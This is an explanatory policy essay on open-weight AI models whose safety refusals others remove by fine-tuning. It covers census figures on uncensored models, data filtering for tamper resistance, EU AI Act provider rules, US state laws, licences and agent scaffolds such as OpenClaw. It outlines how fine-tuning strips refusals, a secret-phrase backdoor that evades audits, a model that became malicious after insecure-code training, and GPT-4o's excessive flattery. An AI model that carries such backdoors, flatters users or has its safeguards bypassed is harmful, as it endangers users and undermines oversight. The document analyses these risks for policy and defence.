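These models are now very old, and their answers to harmful requests weren't necessarily useful. Llama-2 would have been little help in building a weapon, even with its refusals removed. But the experiments showed how easily fine-tuning could remove refusals, and that weakness matters more in models with more knowledge.

Bengio and colleagues describe later research in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and the models then unexpectedly gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. Someone who modifies a model and tests only the behaviour they meant to change could miss this.

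### Altered models in circulation

By August 2026, people had fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. At least 1,055 accounts published the originals. The exact figures may be inaccurate because an AI model did the classifying and nobody checked a sample by hand.

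Removing a model's refusals used to require some knowledge of how these models work. In November 2025 an automated tool reduced the job to a single command, and the number of new original releases of models with refusals removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

The resulting harm is harder to measure. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The others included general chatbots and document-processing tools. Some users want fewer refusals for legitimate reasons, such as testing a company's network security or writing crime fiction. An application's presence on GitHub also doesn't show that anyone has been hurt. The evidence is much clearer for images. According to Bengio and colleagues, people who make AI-generated child sexual abuse material most commonly use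 modified open-weight image models.

Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with removing refusals. In November 2026 Han and Takahashi published measurements of what it does to safety in practice. They compared publicly shared versions of two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with the developers' own assistant versions. Their tests gave scores out of 100 on four measures, and the average changes were as follows (a minus sign means worse than the developer's version):

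| Measure | Llama versions (8) | Qwen versions (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

Han and Takahashi conclude that the damage is systematic but "not a uniform safety collapse". The Llama averages probably overstate the loss of safety, because one of the eight versions is Meta's raw pretrained model, which never had assistant training. Without that model, the average falls in the first two rows shrink to about 3.1 and 0.6 points. Individual versions ranged from 14 points worse at refusing harmful requests to 6 points better. A model's label is a poor guide to its behaviour, since one version whose publisher had deliberately removed its refusals lost only about 2 points.

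Surprisingly, fine-tuning made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, which would annoy users but is the opposite of the danger that Qi and colleagues warned about. The sample was small, and the researchers chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so the averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole. The results still suggest that someone who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose can't predict the effect on safety and has to measure it.

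Han and Takahashi also built a small patch that restores some of the lost caution without retraining the model. On the Llama versions, it raised the score for refusing harmful requests by about 8.5 points, bringing the average above that of Meta's own version. The patch could help a company that wants to use somebody else's fine-tuned model safely, but it doesn't stop a person who wants to remove the refusals, because that person won't install it.

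### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive deliberate fine-tuning, a property called tamper resistance. Most attempts add further training to a finished model, and they have done badly. Some of these methods aim to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous subject, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. Inventors of new defences often report much better results, but Casper and colleagues put the record at only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when other researchers do the attacking. (A step is one round of adjustments to the model's parameters.)

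O'Brien and colleagues tried preventing the model from learning the subject at all. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data. The filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list that another AI model had drawn up from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in.
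2. A small trained classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about dangerous biology.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining collection. Many of those documents were harmless, but the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The two-stage filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

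The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text on the forbidden subject, more than ten times what the best later-stage defences could resist. Filtering also protects against restoring the knowledge by accident, since fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't bring it back. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading later-stage defence.

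Running 10,000 steps costs less than it sounds. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 if each processor rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing time, and note that the research dataset and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make. The need for such data might stop a lone amateur, but probably not a government.

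Filtering also can't stop someone from supplying the missing information when they use the model. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer along with each question. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. That is reassuring for facts that are easy to look up, but less so for a long project in which the model has to understand and combine many papers. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied passages, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

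Filtering suits some dangers better than others. Making a biological weapon takes precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive from almost any part of its training data. Filtering is difficult for computer security because the knowledge needed to attack a network overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it. Casper and colleagues also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues tested the knowledge of fairly small models with multiple-choice questions, which doesn't show that a large filtered model couldn't help with a real attack.

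Few developers report doing much of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten popular open-weight models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported testing what happened when an adversary fine-tuned its model. Some companies may do more than they publish. OpenAI's test addresses the right question, which is how dangerous a model would be in the worst version someone else could make. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that OpenAI's adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's threshold for high capability.

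### Why nobody can recall the weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for every user. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers found a similar flaw in that model, a corrected version would reach only the people who chose to install it.

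A hosting site can delete its own copy of the model. Bengio and colleagues (2026) consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find the file elsewhere or use a copy they saved earlier.

Copying makes deletion even less effective. Most people can't run a large model on a home computer until someone compresses it, and 10a Labs found that the account that compresses an altered model is usually not the one that altered it. On average, there were 2.4 compressed copies for every altered original. One account that had published 936 compressed copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says its models still exist as copies elsewhere.

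Hosting sites can forbid models altered for harmful purposes, but they have trouble enforcing such rules. *Consiglieres in the Shadow (2025)* identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, of which the site had labeled only 16.5% "Not-For-All-Audience" under its content policy. An altered model looks much like any other file, and testing every upload would take a great deal of work on a site that, according to Gomes, had more than two million public models in 2025. The rate may also be low because the site is reluctant to treat every model with fewer refusals as a violation.

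The compressed copies may be a better target for enforcement than the originals. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a hosting site could affect a large share of the supply by persuading a few people to screen what they convert. But one of those accounts had converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them uncensored, so banning it would remove far more legitimate models than altered ones.

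### Do closed models have the same weakness?

Gomes argues that restricting open weights would not address the real problem. Fine-tuning removed the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, as readily as those of Llama-2. A ban on releasing weights would leave this vulnerability in any closed model that customers can fine-tune. The ban would also take useful models away from countries and researchers who can't afford to train their own, and might push users towards unsupervised suppliers.

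Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, reply that a provider can detect misuse of its fine-tuning service and revoke access. The provider can also limit how much a customer uses the model, investigate complaints, add new safeguards or withdraw the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this with that copy.

Harmful fine-tuning is harder to detect than some expect, judging by experiments that Qi and colleagues ran in 2023. OpenAI's checks on training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples they uploaded. The researchers also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but encouraged obedience, and these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 0% to 87%. In another test, they trained the model to comply with harmful requests that included a secret phrase. Without the phrase, it gave the worst kind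 of reply to only 4% of harmful requests, so it might have passed an audit, but with the phrase the rate rose to 63%. Providers' checks and attackers' ways of evading them may both have improved in the three years since.

The point about revocation is much stronger, because although closed models have the same technical weakness, their providers can stop the resulting harm from continuing. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI their findings before publication, and OpenAI could then change its service for every customer. A provider that misses an attack during training can also notice it later, when the customer asks the altered model for malware, and it usually has an account and a payment method to trace.

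This advantage matters more as models become more capable. For a weak model, the benefits of openness may easily outweigh it. Bengio and colleagues discuss judging each release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. This test is sensible, but many small increases can add up to a large one. In early 2026 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The world may therefore not have long to prepare between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and an open-weight model with the same ability that anyone can alter.

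### Foreseeable, cheap and often anonymous

The developer of an open-weight model can foresee the alteration, as Reed-Prentice could with its safety gate. Researchers have reported repeatedly since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and Toh and Jain cite a team that removed the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model for under $200. A developer that releases a model today should assume that someone will release a version without refusals, probably soon.

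A developer may foresee the alteration but be unable to prevent it. No training method makes refusals permanent, and a rule that held developers responsible for every altered copy might end open releases. But before release, a developer can decide what goes into the pretraining data, test the worst version others could make, and give the model to a small group. These options are gone after release, so for dangerous knowledge such as weapons biology, the developer is probably the cheapest cost avoider. The developer is a weaker candidate for abusive language, because filtering the pretraining data doesn't prevent it.

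The warning that New York courts expected from Hobart would be useless against deliberate removal, because a person who strips out a model's refusals knows what is missing. It could help prevent accidental weakening. A developer can tell customers, at almost no cost, that fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken refusals and that they should test the model again afterwards. A company that then gives schoolchildren an untested model would have little excuse, since it chose the training data and only it could have tested the result.

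People who remove safeguards on purpose are the most obviously responsible and often the hardest to reach. Of the accounts in 10a Labs' census that published original altered models, 61% published only one, and a victim may have only an account name to identify the person responsible. Some modifiers are not anonymous, though. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an altered version of a model made by the French company Mistral, and other accounts then published 73 repackaged copies. A victim could easily find Venice.ai but might struggle to show which of those copies an attacker had used.

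Technical tracing may lead investigators to the wrong party. Hidden marks in a model's output often become undetectable after ordinary compression or fine-tuning. Other methods compare two models' parameters to work out whether one descends from the other. These can show that a harmful model began as Llama or Qwen, but not who altered it. Meta and Alibaba are also much easier to sue than a pseudonymous account, so claimants may pursue them even when the modifier did nearly all the harm.

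## Who counts as the provider of a modified AI model

A regulator that finds an open-weight model with its refusals removed has to decide who, if anyone, has broken a rule. The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change must be before the modifier becomes a provider.

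### The one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations).

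The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, such as threats to public health or security. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate smaller models individually.

Some modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original model. For them, a fixed line replaces the relative one:

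- If the original model has systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For other models it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission uses 10²³ as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

A new provider's duties are mostly limited to the modification. The provider must document what it changed, summarise the training data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. But someone who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk has much heavier duties, including notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing its systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

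The test appears unchanged so far in 2026. In April, the European Commission still gave the same criterion and fallbacks in its official answers, but warned that its approach might change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the 10²⁵ threshold changes, the first fallback threshold will change too.

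Enforcement has also begun. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, and on 24 August its AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Ten million tokens against five trillion

For many large language models, training computation is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process calculates how to adjust the parameter.

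Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning usually runs through the same 70 billion parameters, so the parameter count cancels out and the test is effectively whether the modifier trained the model on more than 5 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 500,000 times less than the line, and researchers have removed refusals with only ten examples. The table also includes 300 million tokens, the amount that researchers used to attack models whose training data they had filtered for dangerous biology:

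| Training of the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback line, if the modifier can't estimate the original computation | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Heavy fine-tuning to restore filtered knowledge | 300 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

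Removing safeguards therefore takes far too little computation to meet the compute test. Even the fallback threshold, which applies to modifiers who don't know about the original model's training, is about 8,000 times higher than the computation required. Oddly, for this model the fallback threshold is 63 times lower than the threshold for modifiers who do know. This probably matters little in practice, since developers often publish their parameter and token counts.

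### Could the general wording still apply?

The one-third criterion is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that whether a change is significant depends on the individual case. Someone could therefore modify a model using very little computation and still significantly change its systemic risk. For example, if a highly capable model used to refuse to help with biological weapons and now helps, the danger to public health has arguably changed.

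But the Commission's reasoning elsewhere counts against this reading. The Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and a provider can't get its model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards. If adding refusals doesn't take the systemic risk away, it is hard to argue that removing them creates it. A supporter of the broader reading could reply that refusals can reduce a risk without eliminating it, and that the test for modifiers depends on how much the risk has changed, whereas membership of the class is yes-or-no.

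The European Commission also says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which it describes as using more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. Footnotes in the guidelines similarly tie a modifier's duty to notify the Commission to the compute threshold. The Commission evidently wasn't thinking of someone who removes a model's refusals with a tiny dataset. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a broader reading is possible, though unlikely for now.

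The broader reading would achieve little for the 70-billion-parameter model. At 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, so unless the Commission has designated it individually, the Act's model rules don't require its provider to make it refuse anything. A modifier who became its provider would mainly have to document the removal of the refusals. A modifier who released the result under a free and open-source licence would be exempt from most of that duty, and would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the new training data.

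Volunteers who modify a model may not count as providers, whatever the model's size. Under the Act, placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity, though the model itself can be free. Someone who posts an altered model as a hobby could argue that this isn't a commercial activity, much as a volunteer could under the EU's product liability rules.

If a model has systemic risk, its original provider has to keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's life. The Commission argues that large-scale modifiers should have duties because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such big changes will affect the risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, and the removal of refusals is especially foreseeable. The EU's model rules therefore make the original developer responsible for this problem if the model is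 powerful enough to have systemic risk, and make nobody responsible if it isn't.

### Why the line is so high

The Commission mainly wanted to let companies build on existing models without much regulation. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records has hardly created a new model, and thousands of businesses do something similar. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and describes the criterion as forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more computation, and it didn't want the rule to depend on the model's size.

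Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, suggest that such a criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not catch too many people. The one-third rule doesn't catch too many people and is reasonably easy to measure, since the Commission accepts estimates of computation within 30%, but it tracks risk poorly.

The computation threshold is doubtful even as a measure of capability. Williams and colleagues describe research on improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much more capable and stay far below the threshold.

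The Commission's Joint Research Centre has explored ways to measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. One method compares the capabilities of the original and modified versions, or their answers to individual questions. Another uses indirect measures of how the modifier altered the model. A direct comparison could detect the removal of refusals if it included enough harmful requests. It might also flag many harmless modifications, because ordinary fine-tuning often shifts test scores by several points.

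Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of the risks that a modification introduces or increases. This is probably the better approach. The threshold gives large modifiers a clear answer, and the assessment can cover small but dangerous changes. The drawback is that a start-up could no longer be sure, just from calculating its compute, that the rules don't apply to it.

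### Rules that depend on purpose

The AI Act has a different test for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in employment and law enforcement. A model is the trained core, while a system also has the other parts that people need to use it, such as an interface. Under Article 25, anyone other than the original provider becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of the following:

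- putting their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifying such a system, so that it remains high-risk
- changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its conformity assessment (the check it makes before sale) and the modification either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

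Suppose a recruitment agency sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. Even if the agency used no training computation, it can become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and register the system. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that such rules effectively transfer regulatory duties from the original provider to the modifier. The chatbot's maker must still cooperate with the agency, unless the maker had clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system.

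Article 25 fits the recruitment agency well because the agency knows what it wants the chatbot to do and the chatbot's maker may not. It does less about a general chatbot without refusals, which has no high-risk purpose as the Act defines it. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

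A company can become the provider of another developer's model without changing it. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes use of its model there, and a company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. This rule is sensible, because the developer did what it could to stay out of the market. But it is strange beside the one-third rule, under which someone who removes every refusal from a model may have no provider duties.

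Bans on particular purposes can cover small modifications. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexually explicit content of people without their consent, which news reports often call "nudification" apps, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban can apply to an app built on a lightly fine-tuned image model because it doesn't depend on the amount of computation used. Williams and colleagues describe a similar British proposal, an offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The word "optimised" is useful because it describes what the fine-tuner did.

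These bans work best when a product has one obvious use. It is hard to give an innocent explanation for an image model fine-tuned on thousands of pictures of undressed people, but a seller could still describe it as a tool for artists, just as sellers of diesel delete kits label them for racing only. A text model without refusals is even harder to ban, because the same model might write malware for one user and a crime novel for another. Legislators could ban it only by banning the removal of safeguards in general.

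### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for many modified versions. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new model only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Otherwise, the altered model was a "derivative" of the original. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives caused or materially enabled critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

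California's threshold was fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that was 30% of the original computation, close to the EU's threshold of one third. Under either threshold, someone who removed a model's refusals by training it on 10 million tokens would not have had a developer's duties. But SB 1047 explicitly required the original developer to take care over what such people might do. Because California's threshold was fixed, it fell to 3% of the original computation for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, so more modifiers would have become developers as models grew.

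Open-weight developers objected that they can't control a model after releasing it. The bill partly met this objection by requiring reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The objection still had some force, because if someone will foreseeably remove the refusals from a very dangerous model, reasonable care might mean not releasing its weights at all. Supporters could answer that withholding the weights is right for a model that could enable mass casualties.

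Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on where people would use a model. The first objection has some support, since a modifier can cheaply specialise a small model by fine-tuning it.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that, like its predecessor, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 has no equivalent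 of the earlier rule on derivatives. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but a person becomes a "frontier developer" only by using that much computation themselves. Someone who downloads a covered model and removes its refusals therefore has no duties under the law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither state has put a duty on ordinary modifiers. Both laws may still produce useful evidence, because a developer's published framework could show whether the developer considered what outsiders would do to its model.

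### What licences can require

A developer can try to use a model's licence to limit what people who modify the model do with it. Some licences prohibit particular uses and require anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same prohibitions. Others come with a separate acceptable use policy. Developers of closed models often forbid customers from bypassing safety features, and they can close the account of anyone who does.

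Restrictions of this kind are fairly rare for open-weight models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found acceptable use policies for 21.2% of them. Another 61.4% used permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use and alter a model for almost any purpose. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but their model cards (the documents that describe each model) don't mention it.

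Enforcing a use policy is difficult for several reasons:

- **Consent.** US courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, without making users notice or accept them. Someone who downloads a compressed copy from a third account may never have seen the original terms.
- **Conflict.** A permissive licence grants broad rights, and a separate policy that takes some of them back may have no effect.
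- **Copyright.** Open-source licences rely on copyright, but courts may decide that a model's parameters aren't copyrightable, because no human wrote them.
- **Detection.** The developer usually can't see what people do with a downloaded model.

EU law also gives developers a reason to keep their licences loose. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to supply technical documentation, but they lose this exemption if the licence restricts use too much. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous applications, so a developer could probably forbid using the model to build weapons and keep the exemption. But the Commission also expects licences to let anyone alter the model freely, so a developer that forbids removing the model's refusals might lose the exemption.

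Documentation is less demanding for modifiers and may be easier to improve. Under the AI Act's standard forms, providers should include information about modified or fine-tuned models, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Nearly all the models that Chae and colleagues studied had a model card, and about three-quarters of the cards included some safety information. But many contained only a vague warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no explanation of how anyone had tested it. The most popular models were no better documented than the others.

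Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that records where a model came from, how its developer trained it to behave and how it performed in safety tests. They would combine the card with standard use policies and licences written for open-weight models. The card could help a company avoid building on a model with weakened refusals, even if no court enforced the licence. But a person who removes refusals on purpose could leave the card blank.

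### Should modifiers have duties of their own?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to deal with risky modifications. They could regulate the people who modify models, require original developers to guard against modification, or rely on negligence law and voluntary guidance.

Regulating the original developers means there are fewer companies to regulate. A government could make them test how dangerous their models become after modification, check who their customers are and cut off anyone who fine-tunes a model on prohibited data, but many of these measures are impractical once the weights are public. Original developers also can't predict every modification, and if they are liable for too many, they may forbid useful ones. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the developer isn't allowed to do. Williams and colleagues suggest closing this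 loophole by assigning responsibility to whoever has economic control of the work.

Negligence law and guidance are easier to introduce, and they don't burden modifiers who cause no harm. But a court normally acts only after an injury, and few victims could prove which version of a model an attacker had used. Governments could make negligence claims easier to prove by presuming responsibility in some cases.

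For direct regulation, Williams and colleagues sketch a test with three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards?
3. If not, did the modifier have another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk? Examples include a warning from the original developer, a big improvement at dangerous tasks or the use of a lot of computation.

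A modifier has duties if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. The modifier would have to register with the authorities and describe the change and its purpose. They would also have to show that the change doesn't raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that they have dealt with the risk, for example by using the model only in a restricted environment.

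Unlike the one-third rule, this test can cover a person who deliberately strips out refusals, because they meet the second condition however little computation they use. Most businesses that fine-tune a model would still have no duties. A security company that needs a model without refusals could keep it on its own network. Williams and colleagues would also consider an exemption where the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards, which would cover people who alter weak models to write fiction.

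The worst offenders won't register, but a registration requirement would still give the authorities a rule to enforce. They could act against a known company for selling an unregistered altered model without first proving that the model had hurt anyone, much as the EPA can act against a seller of emissions delete kits without showing that the exhaust made a particular person ill. A hosting site could also ask for proof of registration before accepting a model that its publisher advertises as uncensored. Anonymous accounts would remain a problem, and overly strict requirements might drive users to hosting sites that have none.

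The second question, which depends on what the modifier knew, could also reward ignorance, because a company that weakens refusals by accident and never tests its model may never find out. The third question partly fixes this, because a clear warning from the original developer would give the company a reason to suspect a problem. Legislators could fix it more directly by requiring a basic safety test from any company that offers a fine-tuned version of a covered model to the public.

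Smaller modifiers may struggle to comply. Williams and colleagues worry that compliance costs would burden start-ups most, and that modifiers may know too little about the original model to judge its risks. They would let a modifier rely on the original developer's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) if the modifier showed that it still covered the modified model. For an open-weight model, this would work only if the developer had published a safety case that covered modification, so rules for modifiers would probably need rules for original developers too.

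Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance first, then rules for original developers. They would regulate modifiers directly only if modified models still caused enough harm. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of such harm, which supports waiting to regulate modifiers. But they also think cases may be scarce because it is hard to connect a harm with a particular modification. If so, governments could wait a long time for evidence that nobody can collect, and no later law could withdraw the modified models people had already downloaded.

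## Software that turns a language model into an agent

An outsider can also give a model far more autonomy without changing its parameters, by connecting it to tools through a scaffold. The resulting agent can send emails, spend money and run commands on a computer. A competent programmer can write a simple scaffold in an afternoon. Scaffolds work with both closed and open-weight models, because they only have to send text to the model and read the reply.

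### One errand, step by step

A language model only produces text. It can write "I have paid the plumber", but no money moves unless another program makes the payment.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice in their email and pay it if it's under $300. The scaffold sends the model this request, a list of tools the model can ask for (such as searching email or making a payment) and any notes saved from earlier sessions. The errand might then take four rounds:

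| Round | What the model writes | What the software does | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to search the inbox for the plumber's name | Runs the search and returns two subject lines | Beforehand, by limiting which folders the agent can read |
| 2 | A request to open the newer email | Returns the text of the invoice | Before opening it, though few users would want the interruption |
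| 3 | A request to pay $240 to the account on the invoice | Checks the agent's permissions, then pays | Before the payment, by checking the amount and the account |
| 4 | A final message, and a note about the plumber for next time | Shows the message, saves the note and ends the loop | Afterwards, by reading the log and calling the bank |

The model retains nothing between rounds, so the scaffold sends it the whole history each time. Long-term memory is usually a set of files that the scaffold adds to the model's input.

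Round 3 is the last point at which the agent can be stopped without any loss, and the scaffold's author decides what happens there. The author can write code that blocks any payment above $300, or that waits for the user to click a button, and the model can't bypass either one with anything it writes. Or the author can only state the $300 limit in the model's instructions. The model will usually follow them, but nothing stops the payment if it doesn't.

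Repeated approval also wears people down. An agent fixing a software bug may go through hundreds of rounds, and a user who has approved the first fifty without finding a problem will probably stop reading the requests or turn them off. Drivers have the same trouble watching for rare failures in a car that steers itself.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, the scaffold that made the idea popular, in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a few goals, and AutoGPT repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next action. By default, it waited for the user to type "y" before running each command. Its documentation advised against using "continuous mode", which removed this step. Within days, somebody had turned on continuous mode and told the agent to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted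 on Twitter. AutoGPT was bad even at simpler tasks, and often repeated steps without making progress.

GPT-4 was mainly a chat model, so it is close to being a product that outsiders made autonomous when its maker hadn't designed it for that. But OpenAI had foreseen the possibility. Before releasing GPT-4, it let an outside group test whether the model could operate by itself in a simple loop. It had also announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT use other services.

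Developers now train many models specifically to use tools and work through long tasks, and they advertise these models as agents. Someone who connects one of them to a scaffold chooses its permissions and instructions, but is hardly adding an ability that its developer never considered. It is still fair to say that a hobbyist who connects an old open-weight chat model to a web browser is using it for something it was never designed to do.

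OpenClaw is the best-known scaffold of the current generation. A single developer, Peter Steinberger, built it, and each user runs a copy on their own machine (Binns, 2026, *OpenClaw and Moltbook*). Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it spread suddenly after a post on the forum Hacker News in late January, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Willison (2026) used the project's own records to trace its names from Warelay through Clawdbot and Moltbot to OpenClaw.

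Users give it broad access. According to It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?*, they message it through WhatsApp, Telegram or similar apps, and it can read and answer their email, manage their calendar, control their browser and run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Some people bought a separate Mac mini to run it on. Fortune (2026) describes it as "always on", whereas an ordinary chatbot waits for a prompt.

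OpenClaw doesn't include a model. The user connects it to a company's model through a paid account, or to an open-weight model that may run on the same machine, and can switch between them. The company that trained the model, the author of the scaffold and the person who set the permissions may therefore be unrelated parties.

The project soon stopped being one person's hobby. Willison noted that in February 2026 Steinberger announced he was joining OpenAI and would hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation. In March the Chinese company Tencent launched a set of products built on OpenClaw. OpenAI would now struggle to argue that it doesn't know what outsiders build around its models, since it employs the person who built the most famous example.

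### An assistant that reads strangers' email

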